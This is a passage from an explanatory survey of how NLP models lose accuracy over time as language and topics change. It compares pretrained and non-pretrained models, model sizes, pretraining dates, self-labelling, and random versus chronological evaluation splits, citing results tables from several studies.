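Published rates of degradation can suggest which models to check first. A classifier that depends on current names or political topics needs checking more urgently than one that predicts star ratings. To estimate how quickly its own model degrades, a team needs labelled text from at least two periods of its own data. It also needs labelled text from the time in between if it wants to tell slow drift from a sudden drop.

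## Does the kind of model change the rate of decay?

Two models trained on the same labelled text can go out of date at different rates. The largest difference is between models with and without pretraining. Among pretrained models, size, architecture and the date of pretraining matter less, and studies partly disagree about their effects.

### Models with and without pretraining

Agarwal and Nenkova compared five models on four tasks: finding names in tweets, restoring capital letters in news sentences, recognising negative Amazon reviews and assigning *New York Times* articles to sections such as sports or business. Four of the models used pretrained representations: GloVe, GloVe combined with ELMo (a 2018 model that represents each word according to the sentence around it), BERT and RoBERTa. The fifth was a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word. It started with random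 word representations, so it could learn only from the labelled examples.

The first table gives the anchored deterioration scores, and the second gives the anchored adaptation scores. Asterisks mark scores that differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

| Deterioration | No pretraining | GloVe | GloVe and ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Names in tweets** | −6.6* | −1.3 | +0.7 | +2.7 | +3.2 |
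| **Capital letters** | −1.5* | −0.6* | −0.6* | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| **Negative reviews** | −0.2 | +0.8 | +2.6* | +2.4* | +2.5* |
| **News sections** | −5.7* | −2.7* | −3.9* | −4.6* | −3.7* |

| Adaptation | No pretraining | GloVe | GloVe and ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Names in tweets** | +6.4* | +4.1* | +1.5* | +1.1* | +1.4* |
| **Capital letters** | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.5* | +0.3* | +0.4* |
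| **Negative reviews** | +9.0* | +10.3* | +5.5* | +4.7* | +2.5* |
| **News sections** | +16.7* | +7.9* | +9.4* | +9.4* | +5.8* |

The models without pretraining deteriorated significantly on three of the four tasks. On the tweets, the model trained on 2014 labels fell from an F1 of 21.8 in 2015 to 10.1 in 2019. The pretrained models deteriorated clearly only on news sections, and lost at most about a point on capital letters. Agarwal and Nenkova think this difference explains why older studies reported more deterioration, since most of them used word counts and no pretraining.

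Newer training data helped in all 20 combinations of task and starting point, and significantly in 18. The gain was usually smaller for pretrained models.

The two tables seem inconsistent on news sections, where GloVe deteriorated less than RoBERTa (2.7 points against 3.7) but gained more from newer labels. On the last test period, 2002–2004, using the oldest labels instead of the newest lowered GloVe's score more than RoBERTa's, by 9.7 points (from 78.1 to 68.4) against 8.4 (from 86.6 to 78.2). GloVe appears to deteriorate less because the later articles were easier for it. With labels one period old, its score rose from 73.0 on the first test period to 78.1 on the last, while RoBERTa's rose only from 84.2 to 86.6.

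Switching to a better pretrained model can raise accuracy more than relabelling does. On tweets from 2019, replacing 2014 labels with 2018 labels raised the GloVe model's score from 54.1 to 63.0. Keeping the 2014 labels and replacing GloVe with RoBERTa raised it to 77.8. On news sections, each change added about ten points. Part of RoBERTa's advantage may come from newer text, because its pretraining data included news up to February 2019.

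### Do larger models age more slowly?

Agarwal and Nenkova also tested three sizes of BERT, with 65, 110 and 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On names in tweets, the gain from newer labels shrank from 3.5 points to 2.2 and then 1.1 as the model grew. On reviews and news sections, where they tested only the two smaller sizes, the gain also shrank slightly. They suggest that a small model retains less from pretraining and so depends more on its labelled examples.

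RoBERTa fits this explanation less well. Its gains on names were 1.9 points for the smallest size, 0.3 for the middle size and 1.4 for the largest, so the middle size depended least on new labels. On capital letters, size made almost no difference for either family.

Medina-Alias and Şimşek (2023), in *The Temporal Persistence of Generative Language Models in Sentiment Analysis*, compared a wider range of model sizes in a competition on classifying tweets as positive or negative. They fine-tuned most of the models on tweets from 2016 and tested them on tweets from 2016, 2018 and 2021. They prompted the largest model, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, without fine-tuning it, using written instructions and either zero or 15 labelled examples. The scores are macro F1.

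| Model | Parameters | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | Change, 2016 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 72.7 | 67.0 | 68.7 | −4.0 |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 74.2 | 67.9 | 68.1 | −6.1 |
| T5 | 222 million | 73.8 | 67.4 | 69.7 | −4.1 |
| T5 | 737 million | 74.7 | 68.2 | 72.5 | −2.2 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 1.3 billion | 72.0 | 68.2 | 67.5 | −4.5 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 6.7 billion | 72.5 | 68.9 | 68.7 | −3.8 |
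| GPT-3, no examples | 175 billion | 70.6 | 63.2 | 64.7 | −5.9 |
| GPT-3, 15 examples | 175 billion | 72.8 | 66.4 | 65.6 | −7.2 |

Larger versions nearly always scored higher, but every model did worse in 2021 than in 2016. Scores fell less for the larger versions of T5 and fine-tuned GPT-3 than for their smaller versions, but fell more for the larger RoBERTa.

The design has only one training period, so it has no aligned scores for 2018 or 2021. GPT-3 with no examples gives a rough check, because it had no 2016 labels that could become outdated. It still lost 5.9 points, more than most of the fine-tuned models, so much of their loss may be due to harder test tweets. The check is imperfect because GPT-3's pretraining was also ageing and the model sometimes answered "neutral", which was not one of the two permitted labels.

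### Does a close fit to one period cause decay?

Holzinger and Colletti made the broadest comparison of architectures and concluded that models which fit their training period most closely lose accuracy fastest. They reason that such models rely on features specific to the period, which are the first to lose their meaning. The evidence for this on text is mixed.

The two text datasets were 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, divided into half-years, and the titles and abstracts of arXiv preprints from 2000 to 2025, divided into years. Models predicted the star rating of each review and were scored by balanced squared error, which averages the squared error for each star rating separately so that the many five-star reviews do not dominate the average. For each preprint, models predicted which of seven subjects it belonged to and were scored by AUC, the probability that a paper on a subject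 gets a higher score for that subject than a paper that is not on it, averaged over the subjects.

Each period had too few examples to train a whole text model from scratch, so Holzinger and Colletti converted every text into RoBERTa's word representations, kept these fixed, and trained small networks on them. The recurrent networks processed the representations in order, the convolutional ones detected short phrases, and the Transformers compared every word with every other. The simplest networks averaged all the words, ignoring their order. For comparison, they froze several pretrained models and trained only a final layer on each.

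The table gives a selection of the results. Lower is better for the Amazon error and higher for the arXiv AUC.

| Model | Amazon, own period | Amazon, later periods | Rise in error | arXiv, own period | arXiv, later periods | Fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, small | 0.681 | 0.797 | 0.116 | 97.9 | 94.7 | 3.2 |
| Recurrent, medium | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 | 98.1 | 95.2 | 2.9 |
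| Transformer, small | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 | 98.0 | 95.1 | 2.9 |
| Convolutional, small | 0.746 | 0.860 | 0.114 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 3.4 |
| Word-averaging, small | 0.766 | 0.841 | 0.075 | 97.3 | 93.9 | 3.4 |
| Frozen RoBERTa | 0.856 | 0.944 | 0.088 | 95.9 | 92.3 | 3.6 |
| Frozen ModernBERT | 1.022 | 1.086 | 0.064 | 97.4 | 94.9 | 2.5 |
| Frozen ELECTRA | 0.924 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 91.7 | 84.4 | 7.3 |
| Frozen DeBERTa-v3 | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 | 92.6 | 86.1 | 6.5 |

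The Amazon results are reasonably consistent with the explanation. The recurrent networks were among the best on their own period, and the medium-sized one decayed most. DeBERTa-v3 fitted its own period less closely and decayed least. But the small Transformer fitted about as closely as the recurrent networks, and its error rose by only 0.090. The error of the largest word-averaging network, which fitted much less closely, rose by almost the same amount (0.089).

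On arXiv, the models that performed worst on their own period decayed most. All the networks trained on top of RoBERTa lost between 2.7 and 3.4 points, but DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA lost about twice as much. Holzinger and Colletti tested eight frozen models there, and ranking them from best to worst on their own period gives the same order as ranking them from least to most decay, except that the top two swap places.

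Holzinger and Colletti argue that RoBERTa's representations already contain most of the information needed to recognise a paper's subject, so no architecture gains an advantage that it could later lose. This explains why the trained networks behave alike, but not why the two weakest models decay fastest.

Whether these two models are an exception depends on how one measures decay. The medium recurrent network's shortfall from a perfect AUC of 100 grew from 1.9 to 4.8 points, or to about 2.5 times its original size. DeBERTa-v3's grew from 7.4 to 13.9 points, or to 1.9 times its original size. Proportionally, the closer fit again goes with faster decay. But a ratio favours this conclusion, because if every model lost three points, the most accurate one would show the largest proportional increase in its shortfall.

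An experiment by Medina-Alias and Şimşek gives the explanation some independent support. They tracked T5's scores while fine-tuning it on the 2016 tweets. T5 learned the two permitted labels within a few hundred training steps, and further training lowered its scores on the later tweets. They attribute the drop to T5 forgetting what it had learned in pretraining. Holzinger and Colletti propose a different mechanism, but either one would make long training on one period harmful.

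### What else differed between the models?

The number of trainable parameters also varied widely in Holzinger and Colletti's comparison. On Amazon, the final layer added to each frozen model had 769, while the other networks had between 83,000 and 2.2 million. The frozen models may have decayed less simply because they had so little capacity to fit the training period. Within the other families, size had no consistent effect. Between the smallest and largest versions, the rise in error increased from 0.075 to 0.089 for word-averaging networks, decreased from 0.114 to 0.078 for convolutional networks and barely changed for Transformers.

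Another limitation is that all the architectures used RoBERTa, which had been trained on text up to early 2019. Even a network trained on reviews from 2014 therefore used representations learned partly from later text, which probably reduced the measured decay and made the architectures look more alike. The results show how different ways of combining RoBERTa's representations age, and may not apply to recurrent networks or Transformers trained entirely on old text.

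The frozen models also differed in their pretraining data. ModernBERT, released in late 2024, decayed least on arXiv and second least on Amazon. Its pretraining data may include text from most of the test years, in which case its stability is weak evidence about its architecture.

Holzinger and Colletti also write that the models that fit the Amazon data most closely end up among the least accurate on reviews from far enough in the future. The averages over all later periods don't show this, since the fastest-decaying recurrent network still had a lower error than the frozen DeBERTa-v3 (0.824 against 0.849). The order does reverse for models trained only on the first half of 2014. Of these, recurrent networks averaged an error of 1.101 on later reviews, and word-averaging networks averaged 0.993. By the 2017 cutoff, the recurrent networks again had the lower error. As with the yearbook portraits,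 the reversal may reflect a shortage of early training data more than the passage of time.

### A large gap in time: Early Modern Dutch

Differences between pretrained models might be easier to see over centuries than over years. Verkijk, Vossen and Sommerauer (2025), in *Language Models Lack Temporal Generalization and Bigger is Not Better*, used software transcriptions, with some errors, of handwritten Dutch East India Company records. Historians had marked the words that refer to events, such as a ship leaving or a mutiny, in 15 documents dated from 1618 to 1777. A model had to find these words.

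Verkijk and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models on 14 of the 15 documents and tested them on the remaining one. They did this for each document with five seeds, which gives 6 × 15 × 5 = 450 fine-tuned models. They also pretrained a seventh model, GloBERTise, from scratch on the company's archives and tested it in the same way.

| Model | Pretraining text | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
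| GloBERTise | The company's archives | 117 million | 0.56 |
| mBERT | Modern, many languages | 179 million | 0.50 |
| GysBERT | Dutch from 1500 to 1950 | 110 million | 0.49 |
| GysBERT-v2 | The same, plus the archives | 110 million | 0.48 |
| XLM-R | Modern, many languages | 279 million | 0.46 |
| BERTje | Modern Dutch | 109 million | 0.45 |
| RobBERT | Modern Dutch | 117 million | 0.45 |

XLM-R was the largest model and was pretrained on 2.5 terabytes of text, but it scored ten points below GloBERTise, which Verkijk and colleagues trained on 6 gigabytes with a single processor. XLM-R's scores also varied the most between seeds. Its larger size and additional pretraining text did not make up for the difference between modern and archival Dutch.

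The results are weaker evidence about time itself, because the archives differ from ordinary pretraining text in subject, style and spelling as well as age, and they contain transcription errors. GysBERT was pretrained on Dutch from the right centuries but still scored slightly below the modern mBERT. Adding the archives to GysBERT's pretraining did not help either, and Verkijk and colleagues could not determine why. They suggest that GysBERT's developers may have filtered out the noisiest text, which GloBERTise's training data kept.

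The study also does not measure decay from one period to the next, because the training documents came from both before and after the test document. Scores showed no clear trend over the 159 years. GloBERTise scored highest on a document from 1707 (0.72) and lowest on one from 1713 (0.40), so something other than date must account for much of the variation.

### Does it matter when pretraining took place?

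*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* gives the most direct evidence on the effect of pretraining date, because its models differ in little else. The researchers pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of four versions of a web collection, with cutoffs in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each model on labels from each period of five of Luu and colleagues' tasks and tested it on every period. This adds pretraining date to the temporal matrix as a third dimension. They repeated the procedure with a 20-million-parameter model.

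The table gives the TD scores, in points lost per year of mismatch with the test period.

| Task | Old labels, 1.5 billion | Old pretraining, 1.5 billion | Old labels, 20 million | Old pretraining, 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a news article | 5.63 | 0.59 | 5.82 | 0.02 |
| Party of a politician's tweet | 4.93 | 0.28 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| News summarisation | 2.91 | 0.73 | 0.80 | −0.31 |
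| Type of a name in a tweet | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Conference of an AI paper | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| **Average** | **2.84** | **0.41** | **2.36** | **0.08** |

For the larger model, a year of mismatch in the labels lowered the score about seven times as much on average as a year of mismatch in pretraining. At these rates, three-year-old labels would lower the score by 8.5 points and three-year-old pretraining data by 1.2. Pretraining mismatch still lowered the score when the labels came from the same period as the test. This decline was steeper when the test text was newer than the pretraining data, as in real use, so the average over both directions probably understates the decline in that case.

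The average pretraining loss was much smaller in the 20-million-parameter model, perhaps because so small a model can't retain subtle information about a period. This seems to conflict with Agarwal and Nenkova's finding that larger models have less to gain from new data, but they varied the date of the labels, not of pretraining. Both results would follow if larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining, and so depend more on the date of the pretraining text and less on the date of the labels. The label columns in the table neither confirm this nor rule it out, since the two sizes lost almost the same amount on average when summarisation is excluded.

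Agarwal and Nenkova saw little effect of pretraining date in their own experiments. GloVe and ELMo were not pretrained on any text from 2016 to 2018, yet models using them scored higher on Amazon reviews from those years than on earlier ones. All the pretrained models got worse over time on the news-section task, including BERT and RoBERTa, whose pretraining data overlapped with the test years. These comparisons are too coarse to reveal an effect of 0.4 points a year, because the reviews may have become easier to classify and the pretrained models differed in size, architecture and amount of data.

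A cleaner test needs models that differ only in their training cutoff. Some now exist, such as the yearly versions of ChronoBERT from 1999 to 2024. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists them among other model families with controlled pretraining dates.

Ushio and Camacho-Collados asked whether recent pretraining removes the need for recent labels. Their ten models had pretraining data ending between early 2019 and late 2022, so only some had seen text from the test periods. For finding names, training on the mixture of old and new tweets improved scores by 3.5% in models whose pretraining covered the test period and by 3.8% in the others. For checking what a name refers to, the improvements were 2.1% and 1.9%, and for topics 2.0% and 0.6%. Recent pretraining did not reduce the benefit of recent labels. Pretraining date could still affect scores, because a newer model could score higher with both sets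 of labels and still gain as much from the newer set.

### Can recent unlabelled text replace recent labels?

Unlabelled text costs much less than labelled text, so developers would like to update a model without paying annotators. One method is further pretraining, in which a pretrained model continues training to predict words in text from the new period before it is fine-tuned on the old labels.

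Luu and colleagues tried this with GPT-2. They also ran it on old text from the same source to test whether the text's recency matters or only its subject and style. The table gives scores on the newest test period, and its first three columns use the oldest labels.

| Task | No further pretraining | Further pretraining on old text | Further pretraining on new text | New labels, no further pretraining |
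|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a politician's tweet | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 78.0 |
| Type of a scientific term | 57.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 72.5 |
| News summarisation | 29.0 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 31.8 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 58.3 | 60.1 | 62.3 | 58.3 |

On the politicians' tweets, new text raised the score by 2.4 points and new labels by 29.6. On scientific terms, further pretraining helped a good deal, but old text helped almost as much as new, so the gain came from training on scientific writing of any age. Yelp ratings are an exception, because the age of the labels made no difference and new text helped 2.2 points more than old text. Luu and colleagues' conclusion that further pretraining can't replace new labels holds best for tasks whose labels go out of date quickly.

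Agarwal and Nenkova had less unlabelled text, and ordinary further pretraining caused a drastic drop in their scores. They got better results by fine-tuning on the old labels both before and after the further pretraining. They also tried self-labelling, in which a model trained on the old labels assigns labels to recent text, and a new model is then trained on this text and the old human-labelled data together. The table gives the anchored adaptation scores.

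| | Names in tweets | Negative reviews | News sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT, new human labels** | +1.14 | +4.70 | +9.37 |
| **BERT, further pretraining** | +0.84 | +1.43 | −0.01 |
| **BERT, self-labelling** | +2.27 | +1.56 | +1.14 |
| **RoBERTa, new human labels** | +1.39 | +2.49 | +5.83 |
| **RoBERTa, further pretraining** | −0.84 | +0.25 | −1.34 |
| **RoBERTa, self-labelling** | +1.79 | +1.40 | +1.01 |

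Further pretraining was unreliable, as it was in Luu and colleagues' experiments. Agarwal and Nenkova note that they would have concluded further pretraining worked well if they had tested the names task only on the 2019 tweets. Self-labelling helped in all six cases. Both methods can use the same recent text, but self-labelling trains the model on the task itself, while further pretraining only teaches it to predict words.

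On names, self-labelling even beat new human labels, but the self-labelled model had more training data. It trained on 1,600 old tweets with human labels and 2,000 recent ones with machine labels, while the model with new human labels trained on only 1,600 tweets. Combining old and new human labels worked better than self-labelling. Agarwal and Nenkova don't report adding machine-labelled tweets from the old period, which would show how much of the gain from self-labelling came from recent text and how much from having more examples.

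The advantage did not extend to the other tasks. On reviews, self-labelling gave a third of the gain from new human labels with BERT and just over half with RoBERTa. On news sections, where new labels mattered most, it gave only 12% with BERT and 17% with RoBERTa. An old model assigns labels based on what it learned from old data, so if an article's correct section has changed, self-labelling will repeat the old answer.

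## How different are the results from those of a random split?

Random splits usually give higher scores than chronological ones. *EUROPA* (2024) compared the two on generating keyphrases for judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. With the same type of model, F1 was 14.1 points higher on the random split for keyphrases that appear in the judgment, and 11.1 points higher for those that don't.

The 14.1-point difference combines the effect of staleness with the effect of using different test sets. The random split's test set contains judgments from every decade since the 1950s, while the chronological split's contains only judgments from 2016 to 2023, which may be harder. *EUROPA* also keeps 2011 to 2015 for tuning in the chronological split, so every training judgment is at least five years older than any test judgment.

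### What a fair comparison keeps fixed

A fair comparison needs one test set and two training sets of equal size that differ only in their dates. One model is trained on text written before the test period. The other, called the control, is trained on text that includes some from the test period but none of the test examples. Because both models are tested on the same examples, the difficulty of the test doesn't affect the comparison. The same is true within a column of a temporal matrix.

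Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, made this comparison for language modelling, and Justen and colleagues later adapted the design for their German reader comments. Lazaridou and colleagues used two news collections and a set of arXiv abstracts, and from each they drew 1,000 test documents for every month of 2018 and 2019. They trained one model on everything published up to September 2017. They trained the control on the same amount of text, collected by working backwards from the end of 2019 and leaving out the test documents. Both models had 287 million parameters.

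| | News, 2007–2019 | Larger news collection, 1969–2019 | arXiv abstracts, 1986–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perplexity of the control** | 21.11 | 18.38 | 21.38 |
| **Perplexity of the model trained on earlier text** | 22.45 | 21.33 | 23.07 |
| **Rise** | 6.3% | 16.0% | 7.9% |
| **Control's training text from 2018–2019** | 6.3% | 34.8% | 14.5% |

The rise was largest in the collections where the control had the most text from the test years, and Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the differences between collections to this. The 16% therefore depends on the control's mixture of old and new text, so it is not a general rate at which language models become outdated.

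The gap between the two models widened over the 24 test months. Lazaridou and colleagues tracked this gap because raw perplexity also depends on the documents, and some months had longer documents that were harder to predict. They found similar patterns for five different two-year test periods. On German news, the rise in perplexity was 15.2%. They also trained 11 models on equal amounts of text, moving the end of the training period back in six-month steps to September 2012. Perplexity on text from 2018 and 2019 kept rising as the training period ended earlier.

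A model with 448 million parameters had 5.5% lower perplexity than the smaller one trained on the same earlier text, but it went out of date at about the same rate. By late 2019 it was doing worse than the smaller control. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because both models are tiny by today's standards and too similar in size to show what happens when a model becomes a thousand times larger. The yearly models that Thomas and colleagues trained in 2026 don't show this either, because they are no larger.

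Much of the drop in performance came from new names and topics. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words, such as "Novichok", that were common in the test years but rare or absent before. The older model's perplexity was 110 on these words, compared with 22 overall. It was 695 on a word's first occurrence in a document and 76 on its second, if the first was still in the model's context.

A reading comprehension test also suggests that an old model can handle new information when it is given the relevant text. Models trained on data up to the end of 2008 and up to the end of 2009 both scored an F1 of 0.47 on questions about 2009 news articles, which they could read while answering. But when models had to name government officials from memory, accuracy fell substantially as the gap widened between the end of their pretraining data and the year in question.

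### Headlines and paper titles in Wild-Time

Yao and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, for the two text datasets in Wild-Time. The first consists of HuffPost headlines in 11 news categories, with 2012–2015 for training and 2016–2018 for testing. The second consists of arXiv titles in 172 subject categories, with 2007–2016 for training and 2017–2022 for testing.

The score on held-out examples from the training years is the score a random split of those years would give. That score and the score on later years come from different examples, so Yao and colleagues also trained a model on data from all years and tested it on the later years.

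| Accuracy (%) | HuffPost | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on earlier years, tested on the same years** | 79.4 | 53.8 |
| **Trained on earlier years, tested on later years** | 70.4 | 45.9 |
| **Trained on all years, tested on later years** | 78.1 | 52.1 |

On HuffPost, accuracy fell by 9.0 points, and training on all years recovered 7.7 of them. On arXiv, it recovered 6.2 of the 7.8 points lost. Harder test years therefore seem to explain only a small part of either fall. This check is looser than the one in *Mind the Gap* because Yao and colleagues do not give the size of the combined training set or say whether they removed the test examples from it. A larger training set or leftover test examples could have raised the score.

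The falls in accuracy on Wild-Time are also larger than a typical split date would give, because Yao and colleagues tried a range of dates for each dataset and kept the one with the largest difference between earlier and later years. They also included only datasets with a substantial fall. So Wild-Time is useful for testing remedies, but not for estimating how much a random split overstates accuracy on an average task.

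On HuffPost, the best of the ten alternatives to ordinary training that Yao and colleagues tried on text raised accuracy on later data only from 70.4% to 71.2%, which is less than the variation between seeds. On arXiv, four of the five methods that try to learn patterns that hold in every period did worse than ordinary training. But four other methods, which train on one year after another, reached between 50.2% and 50.4%, closing more than half of the gap. Yao and colleagues suggest that training in this order makes a model favour the last few years. If so, the gain came from giving more weight to recent data, even without any new labels.

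### The argument over standard splits

Researchers disagreed about whether to use random splits before they debated splitting by date. Many language datasets come with one standard split, often based on the order of publication, and researchers report every new system's score on the same test set.

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, argued that relying on a single standard split lets researchers mistake luck for progress. They retrained six taggers, programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, published between 2000 and 2018. On the standard split of *Wall Street Journal* text, every difference in accuracy between two taggers was statistically significant. Most of the ranking held across 20 random splits, but the Stanford tagger, which had ranked just above LAPOS, was significantly better than it in only one split and did worse in two. On a relabelled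 version of much of the same text, it did worse than LAPOS in 14. Gorman and Bedrick recommended using random splits, with a statistical correction for repeated testing. Szymański and Gorman (2020) extended the idea, using repeated splits of several datasets to estimate the probability that one model is better than another.

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues replied that randomly splitting a collection can't show how well a model will perform outside it. On seven tasks, they compared scores from random splits with scores on new samples of the kind of text users would expect the model to handle. Random splits overestimated performance every time. In the worst case, a model that detected swapped words removed 81% of the baseline's errors on random splits but only 45% on new samples.

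That new sample came from a different collection of books, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of time. In three of the tasks, the new sample was later text from the same source, and the drops were real but much smaller. The reduction in errors relative to the baseline fell from 68% to 62% for sorting news headlines, from 12.5% to 9.1% for predicting emojis, and from 9.5% to 6.9% for writing headlines.

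Søgaard and colleagues also ran a controlled test of headline writing. They trained three identical models on about the same number of articles and tested them all on the same headlines from 2004. The score measures how many two-word sequences a generated headline shares with the real one.

| Training articles | Score |
|---|---|
| None (copying the article's first sentence) | 11.0 |
| 1994–1998 | 16.1 |
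| 1999–2003 | 20.8 |
| A random half of 1994–2003 | 20.5 |

Moving the training articles back five years lowered the score by 4.7 points, nearly half of what the newer model had gained over copying. Training on the random half worked almost as well as training on the newest half, so some of the training articles had to be recent, but not all of them. Part of the drop came from a trivial style change. News agencies had been switching from "U.S." to "US", and the older model still wrote "U.S."

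Søgaard and colleagues recommend using several independent test sets, or deliberately difficult splits where that is impossible. But even splits that made the training and test text as different as possible overestimated performance on four of the seven tasks.

### Old text or an overused test set?

A model can do worse on new data because the world has changed, or because researchers have spent years choosing models that happen to suit one test set. The second problem affects both random and chronological splits. The CoNLL-2003 dataset is well suited to checking for it, because researchers have used its 1996 Reuters articles to develop and compare name-finding models for almost 20 years.

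Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, labelled a new test set of Reuters articles from 5 to 7 December 2020, to match the early-December dates of the original test set. They trained 21 models on the original training data and tested them on both sets. F1 on the new set ranged from 20% lower for an early neural network to 1% higher for LUKE, a model based on RoBERTa.

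Two results suggest that overuse of the test set was not the main cause. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 2.7 extra points on the new one, whereas overuse should make improvements shrink on the new set. Overuse should also make models do worse on a fresh test set from the original period. Liu and Ritter made such a set by dividing the old articles again at random, and 15 of the 17 models they report did better on it.

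The evidence is good but not conclusive. Newer models were also pretrained on newer text, which could have hidden some overfitting in the first test. The second test has the usual weakness of a random split: the new training set could include articles from the same few days as the new test set. Liu and Ritter also had the budget for only one such split, which may have been an easy one.

Retraining gives more direct evidence for the effect of time. Liu and Ritter pretrained ELMo on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of the original news from about 2007 to 2011. Its F1 on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8, while its score on the 1996 articles barely changed (92.4 to 92.1). The labelled examples were the same, so the newer pretraining text must account for most of the gain.

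RoBERTa and the largest T5 showed no sign of deterioration in the study. But no model was trained on labels made in 2020, so the result doesn't show whether the 1996 labels were as good as new ones.

### Are the stated probabilities still right?

Accuracy and F1 ignore how confident a model is. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 20% of the comments it rates as 20% likely to be abusive are abusive. Calibration matters to anyone who uses a threshold to make decisions, such as sending every comment rated above 20% to a moderator.

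*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026) measured the effect of random splits on calibration. It used records of 40 million online advertisements shown over ten days in 2014, rather than text, and its models predict whether a user will click. Liu trained three models on five days and tested them on the days that followed, then repeated this with the training and test periods moved one day later. For comparison, Liu also trained and tested the same models on a random split of all ten days.

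AUC measures how well a model ranks clicked advertisements above unclicked ones. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual click rates across 15 bands of predictions. The table compares the random split with the nearest test day, for one seed.

| | AUC gain from random split, first start | Calibration error as % of chronological, first start | AUC gain from random split, second start | Calibration error as % of chronological, second start |
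|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | +0.0135 | 55% | −0.0002 | 52% |
| **DeepFM (neural network)** | +0.0139 | 55% | +0.0008 | 96% |
| **DCN-v2 (neural network)** | +0.0141 | 74% | −0.0009 | 117% |

At the first start, the random split made every model look better at ranking advertisements and better calibrated. At the second start, one day later, the ranking advantage had almost disappeared. Part of the first advantage may have come from having more training data, since the random split had 20% more than the first chronological split but only 1% more than the second. The advantage returned at the second start when Liu tested two or three days ahead, ranging from 0.009 to 0.019.

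For logistic regression, the random split understated calibration error by roughly half at both starts. For the two neural networks, the figures varied so much between seeds that Liu draws no conclusion from them. Calibration error did not grow steadily with the number of days. Ten days of advertising data can't show how large these effects would be for text over several years, but they show that a model's probabilities can be less reliable than a random split suggests even when its ranking is unaffected.

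### When a random split is the better choice

Suppose a historian has 100,000 articles from a newspaper that closed in 1950, labels a random 1,000 and wants a model to label the rest. A random split is the right test here, because the labelled and unlabelled articles are exchangeable and the model will never be used on later articles.

A random split also shows how learnable a task is. If a model scores 60 on next year's text, the task may be too hard for it or its training data may be out of date. A random-split score of 62 would point to a hard task, while a score of 85 would point to outdated training data, unless next year's text is unusually hard.

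Random splits also use data efficiently. In five-fold cross-validation, each of five models trains on 80% of the examples and is tested on the remaining 20%, so every example is used for testing once. A chronological split always reserves the newest examples for testing, though they are probably the most useful for training. A developer can reduce this problem by retraining on all the examples after testing, but the final model is then untested.

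The last advantage of a random split is that researchers can repeat it as often as they like, while a dataset has only one final year. If that year is as unusual as 2019 was in the Twitter name-finding data, a single chronological split will give an unusual result. However, repeating a random split does not show how much results vary from year to year. Twenty random splits of the same articles may give similar scores that are all poor estimates of performance on next year's articles.

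The split should match how people will use the model. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (2026) analyses daily diary entries and separates tests on new people from tests on the same people's future entries. Random splits of the entries sometimes led to the opposite conclusion from these more realistic tests. Splitting by date alone would not be a realistic test for a service whose users are all new, because the same writers could appear in both the training and test sets.

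### What a matrix adds to one chronological split

The result of a single chronological split depends on the date chosen. Liu's AUC gain almost vanished when the date moved by a day, and Yao and colleagues picked the date that gave the largest drop. The many forward cells in a matrix show whether a drop is typical.

A matrix also gives the aligned score for the test period, which a developer needs to decide how to respond to a drop. Suppose a model scores 85 on a random split and 70 on the final year. If a model trained on that year's labels scores 72 there, the year is hard and new labels would add only about two points. If it scores 84, new labels would add about 14. A developer can't tell these cases apart from the random and chronological scores alone, because they are the same in both.

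The backward cells and the cells near the diagonal help to separate ageing from leakage. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* compares random splits with chronological splits in both directions, so some models train on the newest posts and are tested on the oldest. On Twitter 15, the best model's accuracy was at least 39.4% lower on the chronological splits than on the random split, in both directions. The fall could be ageing, if rumours change quickly, or leakage, if the random split put posts about the same event in both the training and test sets. In a matrix with short periods, a single sharp drop next to the diagonal would suggest leakage.

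A controlled comparison needs only two models, but the experiments in *Mind the Gap* still took about 186,000 hours on Google's specialised processors. For large models, a research group may have enough computing power for only a few controlled comparisons at different dates.

### Does the order of the models change?

The wrong model sometimes scores highest on a random split, because the split raises some models' scores more than others. Yao and colleagues repeated their arXiv experiment with a third of the usual training data and reported accuracy on both the training years and later ones. The table shows four of the methods.

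| Training method | Training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.6 | 46.1 |
| CORAL, which makes periods look alike to the model | 52.6 | 42.7 |
| One year after another | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| LISA, which blends examples with the same label | 49.2 | 47.7 |

On the training years, ordinary training did best and LISA did worst. On later years, training on one year after another did best, and LISA beat ordinary training. The differences are larger than the variation between the three seeds.

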